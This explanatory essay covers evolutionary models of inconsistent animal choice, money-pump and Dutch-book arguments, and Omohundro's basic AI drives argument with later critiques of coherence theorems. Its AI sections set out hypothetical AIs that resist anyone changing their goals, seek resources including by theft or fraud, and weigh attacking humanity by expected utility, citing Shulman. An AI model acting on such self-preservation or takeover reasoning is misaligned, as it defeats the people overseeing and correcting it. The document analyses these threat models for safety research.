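John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published one of these models in 2014. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the options available now indicate which will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. The animal tries to gain energy at the highest rate over the long term.

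In a simplified version, a predator chooses among three kinds of prey.

| Prey | Energy | Handling time | Energy per minute | Available after the first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 minutes | 1.0 | No |
| B | 8 | 5 minutes | 1.6 | Yes, if present at the start |
| C | 18 | 10 minutes | 1.8 | No |

Prey that is absent at the start doesn't turn up later. The predator can therefore compare what it would eat over 20 minutes:

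- *A or B*: it can eat A for 20 units, or B four times for 32, so it chooses B.
- *B or C*: it can eat B four times for 32 units, or C and then B twice for 34, so it chooses C.
- *A or C*: it can eat A for 20 units, or C for 18 and then nothing, so it chooses A.

The predator chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. It also changes its mind between A and C when B is added, because with all three present its best plan is C followed by B twice. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice between two others. (This isn't the independence axiom for gambles.)

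A predator with a fixed ranking of the three prey must choose wrongly in at least one pair. If the three pairs are equally common, even the best fixed rankings bring in about 2 per cent less food than choosing correctly in every pair. The university compares the predator to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The better of two houses to buy now can depend on a third, because the renovations take different lengths of time.

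An earlier model, in which the animal risks starvation, gives a similar result. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed that an option the animal does not choose can still insure it against a run of bad luck. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that a well-fed animal should avoid a dangerous place with plenty of food, but can feed there in an emergency. If that place is not available, the animal may have to take more risks now to keep its reserves up.

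An invented example shows how insurance can produce a cycle. A bird will starve unless it finds food today or tomorrow, and once it has eaten it is safe. The same places are available on both days. The hedge has no predators but only a 20 per cent chance of food. In the meadow, a predator kills the bird 8 per cent of the time, and if the bird survives it has a 60 per cent chance of food. The lakeshore always has food, but a predator kills the bird there 10 per cent of the time.

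| Places available | Best plan | Survival | Best plan that starts at the other place | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, meadow | Meadow, then meadow again | 75.5% | Hedge, then meadow | 64.2% |
| Meadow, lakeshore | Lakeshore | 90% | Meadow, then lakeshore | 88.3% |
| Hedge, lakeshore | Hedge, then lakeshore | 92% | Lakeshore | 90% |

Today, the bird chooses the meadow over the hedge, the lakeshore over the meadow and the hedge over the lakeshore. The hedge is worth trying only if the bird can still go to the lakeshore tomorrow.

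### Redescribing the options

In remarks that the Santa Fe Institute reported in 2014, the economist Herbert Gintis said that the animals' choices in McNamara's model only seem to violate the axioms, because there are actually more than three choices. In his view, such apparent violations usually arise when the modeller has ignored the chances that options will appear or disappear.

The economist Amartya Sen had given a human example of the same thing. You accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when the acquaintance also offers you cocaine, you decide to stay at home. The second offer tells you something about the acquaintance that changes what going to tea would mean, so your preference between tea and home has not reversed.

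For the predator, C followed by two helpings of B is a different outcome from C followed by nothing. If the outcomes are total energy over 20 minutes, the predator always takes the larger amount, and one utility function fits every choice. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a post on LessWrong, also treats the behaviour as utility maximisation by an animal that learns from which options are present. Fawcett and colleagues accept part of this. They note that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which may be choices between whole rules for living, whereas experimenters observe single choices from a long series.

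This redescription can be tested, because a biologist could specify total energy, like Grafen's relative offspring, before watching the animal. A predator that took 18 units when it could have had 20 would not fit it. So the models give no reason to think that selection favours inconsistent preferences about what matters to fitness. They do show that a biologist can't infer inconsistency from a cycle of choices among A, B and C. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out that McNamara's model produces violations of independence only when options may be unavailable later.

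The redescription works only while present options predict future ones. Suppose a trader repeatedly offers to swap the predator's prey for another kind, taking a crumb each time. The predator gives up A for B, expecting more B to follow. It then gives up B for C, expecting to return to B. The trader then withdraws B, and the predator gives up C for A. It now has what it started with, minus three crumbs. It wanted as much energy as possible throughout, but it acted as though the trader's offers followed the pattern of its old environment.

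Laboratory tests can create the same problem without a trader, because the options in one trial usually give no information about those in the next. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer argue that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved but differ in a new one. Selection cannot favour one such rule over another for how it would perform in a laboratory.

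### Experiments on bees, birds and worms

The best-known evidence of cyclic choice comes from foraging. Bateson et al. (2002) report two experiments, one by Sharoni Shafir on honeybees in 1994 and a later one by Thomas Waite on grey jays, in which the animals violated transitivity when choosing between pairs of foods that differed in two respects. Animals don't choose the same option every time, so the researchers used two versions of transitivity that apply to frequencies, and the bees and jays violated both. Suppose an animal picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Strong transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

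A simple rule for comparing options on two attributes can produce a cycle. Suppose a bee picks the sweeter of two flowers unless their sugar content differs by 5 percentage points or less, in which case it picks the shallower one. Flower A is shallow with 30 per cent sugar, B is deeper with 35 per cent, and C is deepest with 40 per cent. The bee picks A over B and B over C because they are shallower, but C over A because it is much sweeter. This rule is hypothetical and isn't meant to describe how Shafir's bees chose.

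Adding an option can also change animals' choices. Bateson et al. describe rufous hummingbirds that preferred the less variable of two artificial flowers, but preferred the flower with intermediate variability when there were three. All four birds tested with both two and three flowers picked the intermediate one more often when there were three. Consistent choosers should pick it less often or equally often, since a new option can only take choices away from the old ones.

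The effect might come from the animal's condition. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. If a third source of food leaves a bird less hungry, that alone may change how it chooses between the other two.

Hunger and expectations about the future less obviously explain a cycle of preferences found in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports an experiment in which worms chose between two odours at a time. Many combinations of odours showed signs of intransitivity. The researchers then adjusted the doses of three odours to get a robust cycle, in which the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

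A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. If a third of the worms ranked three odours in the order ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, two thirds would prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The researchers ruled out this explanation and traced the behaviour to single sensory neurons, in which one odour alters the response to a second more than the second alters the response to the first. This is strong evidence that real nervous systems can produce cycles. It is much weaker evidence that worms often meet such cycles in the soil, because the researchers searched for doses that would produce them.

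The same species looks consistent when it chooses food. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* tested whether worms' choices fit a utility function over both the kind and the amount of food, and found that they did. This test is more demanding than checking whether choices between pairs are transitive, which cannot show whether an animal prefers more food to less. The paper also lists bees and slime moulds among the many organisms reported to choose transitively. However, Fawcett and colleagues cite evidence that adding an option can make slime moulds choose one of the existing options more often, as it did with the hummingbirds.

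*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violations of transitivity in mice choosing between rewards that differed in either volume or probability. Each choice involved only one attribute, so a rule like the invented bee's could not have produced a cycle.

*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes from biased choices in monkeys that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". That is true in the sense that selection favours choices that lead to more offspring, whether or not those choices are consistent. But consistency and reproductive success can coincide. In Arbuthnott and colleagues' study of fruit flies, males that followed a consistent order of preference had more offspring.

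### When consistency costs too much

Even an inconsistency that animals act on every day can survive if removing it takes more energy than it saves. The invented bee never has to work out how much extra sugar makes up for a deeper flower. Suppose its rule picks the wrong flower once in 20 visits and loses 10 per cent of the energy from that visit, an average loss of 0.5 per cent. A consistent rival makes no mistakes but uses 1 per cent of its energy to run a larger brain. If offspring are proportional to the energy left over, and the two types start in equal numbers, the inconsistent bees outnumber the consistent ones by about 150 to one after 1,000 generations.

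Brennan and Lo include this kind of tradeoff in their model of evolution. They define intelligence as any ability that increases an individual's reproductive success, and find that the resources it requires can limit how much of it selection produces. The consistent bee's extra ability wouldn't count as intelligence under this definition, because it lowers the number of offspring once the resources used by the brain are counted.

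Whether inconsistent choices persist also depends on which rules mutation can produce. Fawcett and colleagues discuss a model by Waksberg and others in which animals whose choices shift with irrelevant options outcompete rational ones, even though present options don't predict future ones. They object that the model left out the best rule, because none of its rules let an animal take its energy reserves into account. This is a fair objection to calling the winning behaviour optimal, but it matters less if real animals are limited in a similar way, because selection can only act on rules that exist.

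Inheritance can also preserve inconsistent choices, even when a consistent rule exists and has no drawbacks. Suppose the birds that choose best carry two different versions of a gene. When two of them mate, half their chicks on average inherit two copies of the same version and choose less well. Selection then keeps both versions in the population, so birds that choose badly continue to be born.

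Researchers can easily invent a hidden drawback to explain an animal's mistake after seeing it, so these explanations need independent tests. Fawcett and colleagues propose one for the models in which present options predict future ones. If these models are right, many biases should be strongest in species whose environments fluctuate a lot, such as specialist fruit and nectar eaters, and weaker in grazing animals with a steady supply of food. Testing this would require measuring the same bias in many species and recording in detail how their food supplies vary. A faster test might be to breed fruit flies or worms for many generations under different patterns of environmental change and see which biases evolve.

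## Omohundro's argument about self-improving systems

Natural selection can't correct a flaw that never affects reproduction, and it can only act on rules that mutation has produced. A program that can read and rewrite its own code might escape both limits, because it can model a situation it has never encountered and write a new rule for it. Omohundro based his argument on this difference in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which has the mathematics in an appendix, and presented it again in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and several talks.

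According to the theorem Omohundro uses, any agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser can lose resources and get nothing in return. He predicts that an AI able to redesign itself will look for such weaknesses and remove them.

### Why an AI would redesign itself

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes a self-improving system as one that models its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it uses to reason, and can change any part of itself. No such system existed then, though he knew of at least five groups working on one.

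He expected any sufficiently powerful AI to want to become self-improving, because a better design makes every later action more effective. Suppose a chess robot can win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years. If it stops playing for three months to make itself 10 per cent better, it gives up 250 games but wins 10,725 over the ten years instead of 10,000. Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent this by denying a system access to its code, since it could build a second system with the new design or hire someone else to act for it. (The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees about the motive, arguing in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) that an AI would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved versions.)

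The argument is meant to apply to systems of any design, including neural networks and theorem provers, and with any goal. But it assumes that the system has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. A program without goals would have no reason to repair anything.

### Circular preferences

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to show that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular list of axioms, and more convincing to show that violating them leaves the AI worse off. The older theorems don't show this. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that Savage's theorem has no bearing on whether anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms.

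Omohundro's argument starts from the fact that every computation and physical action uses some combination of space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He calls a disposition a vulnerability if it uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. In Omohundro's example, an agent in Palo Alto would rather be in San Francisco. Once there, it would rather be in Berkeley, and in Berkeley it would rather be in Palo Alto. Suppose each drive costs $10 and the agent would pay up to $15 for each move, so every drive seems worth the price. Each round trip costs $30 and brings the agent back to Palo Alto, where it sets out again. If it starts with $900, it runs out of money after 30 round trips.

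A taxi driver who knew about the circle could charge $15 a ride and collect the whole $900 in 20 round trips. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. An agent that valued San Francisco at $15 more than Palo Alto, and Berkeley at $15 more than San Francisco, would pay for two rides and then stay in Berkeley.

The money pump works only if the agent's preferences are strong enough. If the agent would pay only $1 for each move, it wouldn't drive anywhere, and its circular preference would do no harm until someone offered a cheaper way to move.

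An agent that can compare every pair of outcomes and has no circular preferences can rank the outcomes, and so can assign them numbers. Omohundro (2007) called it reasonable to assume that a system can compare every pair, because it might one day have to choose between any two outcomes. Critics reply that an agent can choose between two options without having ranked them.

### Gambles with stated odds

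Besides an order, expected utility requires the agent to value each gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Smith summarises the appendix's argument for this. Suppose an agent values a painting at $100 and a blank canvas at nothing, but would pay $60 for an even chance of one or the other. A bookie sells it the gamble for $60, tosses a coin, and buys back the painting for $100 or the canvas for nothing. The bookie makes $10 a round on average. After 100 rounds the bookie is ahead with a probability of about 97 per cent, and this probability approaches 100 per cent with further rounds.

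This version treats prices as if they were utilities, and taken literally it would count ordinary insurance as a mistake. Suppose someone with a $100,000 house and $20,000 in savings pays $1,500 to insure the house against a 1 per cent chance of burning down. They lose $500 on average. But with logarithmic utility they would have paid up to about $2,100, because losing the house would matter more to them than its dollar value suggests. They value the protection more than the premium, so buying it is not a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense.

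A money pump using Allais's tickets avoids this problem. An agent holds a claim to $2,400 if a trader draws one of tickets 1 to 34, and to nothing otherwise. Like many of Allais's subjects, it would rather have a claim to $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on ticket 1, so it pays the trader $1 to exchange the claims. The trader then draws a ticket and reveals only whether its number is 34 or lower.

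- If the number is higher, the agent wins nothing and has lost $1.
- If it is 34 or lower, the agent has 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. Now that it could have a sure thing instead, suppose it prefers $2,400 for certain. It pays another $1 to change back.

Either way, the agent receives what its original claim would have paid, minus $1 or $2. An expected-utility maximiser can't fall into this trap, because learning that the ticket is 34 or lower doesn't change which of the two claims has the higher average utility. The trap also requires an agent that doesn't anticipate the second exchange, and critics of the theorem emphasise this requirement.

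### Bets when nobody knows the odds

The odds are known in roulette but not in a horse race. Omohundro considers the case of unknown odds more important, because most real decisions resemble it. For example, two drivers may reasonably disagree about which of two motorways will be faster this afternoon.

The vulnerability here is a Dutch bet (or Dutch book), a set of bets that the agent accepts but that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two horses, Ash and Birch, will win. An agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ash wins, and 60 cents for the same ticket on Birch. A bookie who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1. If the agent instead values each ticket at 40 cents and will sell at that price, the bookie buys both for 80 cents and collects $1. The agent is safe only if its two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of the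 two results must add up to 1.

A bookie can also make a Dutch bet against an agent that changes its mind in the wrong way. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance of clouds tomorrow morning and an 80 per cent chance of rain if there are clouds. But if it saw clouds, it would put the chance of rain at only 60 per cent. The bookie sells it, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains after a cloudy morning, with a refund if the morning is clear. The agent also bets the bookie 10 cents, at even odds, that the morning will be cloudy. If the morning is clear, the agent gets its refund and loses the 10-cent bet. If there are clouds, it wins 10 cents but sells the ticket back for 60 cents, a loss of 20, so it loses 10 cents either way.

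An agent that revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule would still value the ticket at 80 cents when the clouds appeared. Omohundro includes this rule in his account of rational behaviour, so his account goes further than Savage's axioms, which don't restrict how a trader's forecasts change over time.

None of this makes the agent's beliefs accurate. An agent that gives a lame horse a 90 per cent chance of winning and its only rival 10 per cent is safe from Dutch bets, but it will probably still lose money betting on the race.

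### What the theorem concludes

According to the theorem, an agent with none of these vulnerabilities behaves as if it maximises expected utility for some utility function and probability distribution. Smith adds that, conversely, an expected-utility maximiser accepts only trades that don't lower its expected utility, so no series of trades can leave it where it started but with less money.

Smith admires the proof for replacing a list of axioms with the single requirement of not being exploitable. He also notes that it assumes something like money, which the agent will give up to reach outcomes it prefers. This assumption affects how widely the proof applies, because an agent that refuses to trade can't lose anything to a bookie, however strange its preferences, though it may still burn fuel driving in circles.

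### Foresight in place of selection

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his conference presentation of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro describes how competition can make agents more rational. Rival traders look for irrational habits they can profit from, and rival species do much the same, so the agents they exploit either change or disappear. He says a self-improving system would also consider flaws that nobody is exploiting yet and remove them if doing so was "not too expensive in terms of resources".

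Suppose an AI that expects to run for ten years discovers a flaw in how it values gambles. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will find the flaw and take $10 million worth of computing time, so the expected loss over ten years is $100,000. If the AI goes by this average, it will pay $5,000 to repair the flaw before it has caused any loss, but it will not pay $200,000. Selection would not favour the same repair in an animal, however few resources it required, because the flaw would not yet have caused any loss.

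A system can avoid circular preferences by storing a number for each outcome and always preferring the higher number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's. Omohundro argued that storing preferences this way, as a utility function, takes few more resources than storing them in another form, so self-improving systems would choose to do it. The agent in Palo Alto would have to give up at least one of its three preferences, but their circularity doesn't determine which one.

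He also traced many inconsistencies to conflicts between parts of a system that are each sensible alone. For example, a robot might have one component for chess and another for checkers. If each can spend the robot's money to take computing time from the other, the robot may pay repeatedly and end up with the same division of computing time it started with. A single utility function, with a fixed weight for each game, would let the robot settle that division once.

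Omohundro expected self-improving systems to contain explicit utility functions, as well as to behave in ways that a utility function can describe. Programmers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that expects its later versions to redesign themselves too has a reason to write its goals down clearly, so that those versions continue to serve them.

### Why rational systems would stay rational

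Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" among systems that improve themselves. He expects self-improving systems to move closer to maximising expected utility, wherever they start. For this to be an attractor, systems that become rational must also stay rational. He thinks they would, because a system evaluates any proposed change using its present utility function. A robot that values only chess would win fewer chess games if it came to value checkers as well, so it would reject the change and resist anyone who tried to impose it.

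Omohundro (2011) presents a theorem about a simplified agent. The agent's mind is separate from its environment, its utility depends only on the environment, and modifying itself uses up some utility. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its utility function.

In 2008, Omohundro discussed three exceptions that arise because real systems are physical objects. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for every hour in which its stored utility function has the value zero. A system very short of resources might delete parts of a long utility function to save storage. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more practical. A system might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them inspect its code. This desire could leave the system worse off if someone attacked, but it would make an attack less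 likely.

Apart from such cases, the process would preserve whatever terminal values the system had when it became able to protect them, unlike natural selection, which removes a type if its values lead to fewer offspring. Omohundro concluded that designers should choose the utility function at the start, because a system that had to write down its own goals might do so in a way the designers disliked.

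### Systems with limited computing power

Omohundro did not think real machines could follow the rule exactly. Consider an agent that acts N times, with A possible actions and S possible observations each time. To find the best action by brute force, it has to check every plan against every possible sequence of observations, which takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps. If N is 20 and A and S are both 10, that is about 2 × 10⁴¹ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take more than 400,000 times the age of the universe to finish.

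So real systems must be somewhat irrational, but Omohundro argues that they won't be irrational in arbitrary ways. Nobody has a reason to build an agent whose goal is to be wrong about the world. Each system is shaped for a purpose, software by engineers, organisms by evolution, and a self-improving AI by its own previous version. He developed this idea in 2011 and in a 2012 book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*.

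A *rationally-shaped* system is the choice of an ideal designer who is fully rational but can build only programs from a limited class C, such as those that fit in a certain amount of memory. Each program M in the class has an internal state, a rule for updating that state after each observation, and a rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer picks the M that maximises

Σ U(s) × P(s | M),

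where s is a whole sequence of observations, U(s) is its value to the designer, and P(s | M) is the probability the designer gives it if M is in control. Rayo and Robson's Nature was a similar designer, but it chose only the individual's utility function and left the reasoning to the individual. Omohundro's designer chooses the whole program, which may contain no utility function at all.

The best program depends on the environment and on how much computing power it has. If food is always to the left and electric shocks are always to the right, a program that always moves left is perfect. If food is at the centre of a grid and shocks are at the edges, the agent needs only a short list of responses, such as moving left when it senses that it is too far right. Learning becomes useful when the designer doesn't know something that the program could find out, such as which of two levers gives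 a reward more often. Programs with more computing power can build models of the world and plan with them, then reason about their own reasoning, and finally redesign themselves.

An invented example shows why a simpler program can be better. The table gives the food each of four robots finds in an hour and, after the slash, the amount left after subtracting the food it uses for computing.

| Design | Computing used | Simple environment | Complex environment |
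|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0.1 | 2 / 1.9 | 1 / 0.9 |
| Fixed responses | 0.5 | 9 / 8.5 | 4 / 3.5 |
| Simple learning | 1.5 | 9.5 / 8.0 | 8 / 6.5 |
| Planning with a model | 5.0 | 9.6 / 4.6 | 14 / 9.0 |

The planner finds the most food in both environments, but in the simple one its extra thinking uses far more than it brings in. Omohundro's own example of a successful simple design is the bacterium *E. coli*, which has only 4,377 genes but survives in frozen soil and stomach acid and senses the best place in the gut.

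This model weakens the conclusion about consistency, because a designer that maximises expected utility may choose a program that does not. The bee from the previous section, which compared flowers by a rule that could make its preferences circular, kept more energy than a consistent rival with a larger brain. If those were the only two programs in the class, an ideal designer who valued energy would choose the inconsistent one. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI should leave a vulnerability in place if checking for it would use more computing than the AI is likely to lose through it.

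In his 2011 slides, Omohundro therefore makes the more modest conjecture that self-improving minds come to approximate the best possible mind for their computing resources. The approximation should improve as those resources grow. How consistent a particular system becomes then depends on the price of computing, the complexity of its environment and the number of potential exploiters, none of which the conjecture specifies.

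### Resources as a means to other ends

Both the theorem and the prediction concern the form of an agent's aggregate valuation, its overall ranking of outcomes and gambles, and leave its terminal values open. Omohundro's examples include systems that aim for money, world peace or chess victories. Even two chess robots can have different goals without either having a vulnerability in its preferences. A robot that values the number stored in its internal register of games won can increase that number and never play again, while one that values winning actual games has no reason to tamper with its register.

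Omohundro nevertheless expects systems with very different values to share some tendencies, which he calls drives. The drive to acquire resources worries him most. A chess robot with twice as many computers can play more games or better ones, and a robot whose goal is peace can use them too. Extra resources do no harm if a system can leave them unused. He therefore expects almost any such system to seek matter, energy, space and time, and to consider theft or fraud unless its goals count against them.

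Resources are only a means to the chess robot's goal of winning games. If an extra computer would let the robot win 100 more games, but earning the money for it would take time in which the robot could have won 150, the robot won't buy it, though an investor who wants wealth for its own sake might. A drive in this sense is a tendency that the system's other goals can outweigh, and Omohundro suggests building in goals that limit how many resources a system will use.

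### Attitude to risk and the chance of conflict

The argument doesn't imply that a self-improving system is risk-neutral about resources, because the theorem leaves open how utility depends on the amount of resources. A robot that wants as many victories as possible, and can turn every unit of resources into one more victory, is risk-neutral about resources. But a robot that wants to win just 1,000 games, and is indifferent to further victories, would prefer enough resources for 1,000 victories to almost any gamble on enough for a million.

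The difference matters most if an AI can try to take resources by force. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) examines AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such an AI than in an overwhelmingly powerful one, because it is less likely to succeed and so has less reason to try. According to Shulman, its choice depends on whether attacking, given the chance of failure, has higher expected utility than cooperating.

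If p is the probability that an attack succeeds, an expected-utility maximiser attacks only if

p > [u(cooperate) − u(lose)] / [u(win) − u(lose)].

Suppose victory would give an AI a million units of resources and defeat would leave it with 1. The table shows how likely victory has to be before each of three AIs would attack, for two amounts that the AI might receive by cooperating.

| Utility of x units | Cooperation gives 1,000 units | Cooperation gives 100,000 units |
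|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1% | 10% |
| log x | 50% | 83% |
| x/(x + 10) | 98.9% | 99.99% |

The risk-neutral AI would go to war even with a slim chance of winning, as in Shulman's earlier argument with Hanson about a war for the solar system. The logarithmic AI would go to war only with at least an even chance. The last AI already has nearly everything it wants at 1,000 units, so it would attack only if it were almost sure to win. All three prefer more resources to less and have no vulnerabilities, so a process that removed only vulnerabilities would not change their different attitudes to risk.

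Shulman draws two suggestions from the comparison for what to do if nobody can build reliably safe AIs. Designers could aim for systems that need few resources to be satisfied, like the last one in the table. People could also commit to making cooperation more rewarding relative to a successful attack, which is the change from the middle column to the right-hand one. The commitment has to be credible, because an AI that expected people to take back the extra 99,000 units would still decide by the middle column.

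## Whether self-modification must end in expected-utility maximisation

Omohundro's theorem about vulnerabilities doesn't by itself show that an AI able to rewrite itself would come to maximise expected utility. For that to happen, the AI must also judge its flaws worth repairing, have a way to choose between possible repairs, and keep its goals afterwards. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions, as well as how much the theorem proves.

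### Options that an agent has not ranked

Omohundro assumed that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose an AI manages a museum's repairs and can restore either a painting or a manuscript, but prefers neither. It does prefer restoring the painting and getting an extra $100 for the museum to restoring the painting alone. If it considered the painting and the manuscript equally good, it would also prefer the painting plus $100 to the manuscript. If it still has no preference between those two, its preferences are incomplete. No utility function represents them, because the manuscript would need the same utility as both the painting and the painting plus $100, which need different utilities.

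A trader might try to profit from this. Suppose the AI starts with the painting plus $100. The trader offers the manuscript in exchange, and the AI may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers the painting alone for the manuscript, and the AI may accept again, leaving it $100 worse off than when it started. But its preferences didn't require it to accept either trade, whereas an agent with circular preferences strictly prefers to make each trade in the series that loses it money.

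The philosopher Elliott Thornley builds on this difference in *There are no coherence theorems*. For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had cited certain theorems as proof that an agent is liable to follow one strategy when another would serve it better by its own standards, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The museum's AI could still swap the painting plus $100 for the manuscript, but it would then refuse to swap the manuscript for the painting alone, so it loses nothing and its preferences stay incomplete.

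Omohundro's theorem is not a counterexample, because completeness is one of its assumptions.

### Do agents gain by filling the gaps?

An agent might still do better by completing its preferences. John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to rewrite itself to fill them. They treat such an agent as a committee that makes a change only if every member approves.

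In their example, David and John share a pizza. They swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

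Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and then receive one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy, and if they have anchovy, it is pepperoni. They would refuse either offer, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. Before they know which pizza they will get, they could agree that John will accept the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities would rise to 2.5 and 2. The agreement gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

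If they started with anchovy three times in four, this agreement would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up the veto with probability one third, the chance of ending with anchovy stays at three quarters, and the remaining quarter changes from mushroom to pepperoni. Both then gain 0.25 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable.

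They acknowledge several gaps in the argument. The committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets the rules for them. The members must also agree about which offers are likely. In a reply to the post, Thornley objects that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the committee votes on each trade separately.

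### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality and proves that it avoids sure losses. An agent following the rule compares whole plans and discards any that is worse than another available plan, or that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Among the rest, it avoids plans that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage, and it may pick any plan that remains.

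The museum's AI can end up with the painting plus $100, the manuscript, or the painting alone. The painting alone is worse than the painting plus $100, so the rule excludes it even after the AI has swapped to the manuscript.

Petersen proves that an agent that looks ahead and reconsiders its plan at every step will never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. This proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for an agent that works backwards from its last possible choices doesn't need this condition. Both proofs exclude circular preferences, so they don't apply to the agent in Omohundro's Palo Alto example.

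The rule also resolves the pizza example. If David and John compare plans before they know what they will start with, they reject the plan of refusing both offers, because accepting both is better for each of them. They can then accept both offers even if, as a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. The gain that Wentworth and Lorell identified comes from planning ahead, and rewriting one's preferences is only one way to get it.

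Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that an agent using the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the rule merely completes them all at once. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. The difference would show up over repeated trials, because another mule with the same preferences might walk to the water, even if we added a little hay. If the mules were indifferent, the extra hay would make them all choose the hay.

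Gaps can also remain after the agent discovers new options. Petersen sorts options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If the museum's AI can rank painting projects only against other painting projects, and manuscript projects only against other manuscript projects, its choice between the best of each remains arbitrary, however many projects it discovers. Some other choices may stop being arbitrary. For instance, an AI that has turned down a well-funded painting project can no longer accept a worse painting project.

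Petersen represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Such an agent is still close to an expected-utility maximiser, but it could remove every vulnerability without ever settling on a single utility function.

### Paying to avoid tiny risks

Continuity is also hard to defend by appealing to exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that philosophers have devised money pumps for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for agents that violate continuity. (Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the one for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.)

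Suppose an AI would pay a penny to remove any risk of nuclear war, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a trillion. Its preferences violate continuity, because it wouldn't accept any chance of war, however small, to save a penny. It gets something it wants each time it pays, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, even if it seems to pay too much.

A swindler could offer such an AI an infinitely valuable result for £100. Bales replies that the AI would have to consider whether spending the £100 elsewhere would give it a better chance of an infinitely valuable result, especially as the swindler might be lying. An AI that violates continuity may therefore have no reason to modify itself to satisfy it. Mathematicians have developed versions of expected utility theory without this axiom, in which an agent can give one value absolute priority over another, as Sinn's creatures did with survival.

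### Is the repair worth its cost?

Even when a flaw could lead to a sure loss, an AI may have little reason to remove it. Bales points out that company boards operate in highly competitive markets but often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Either hardly anyone exploits these preferences, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

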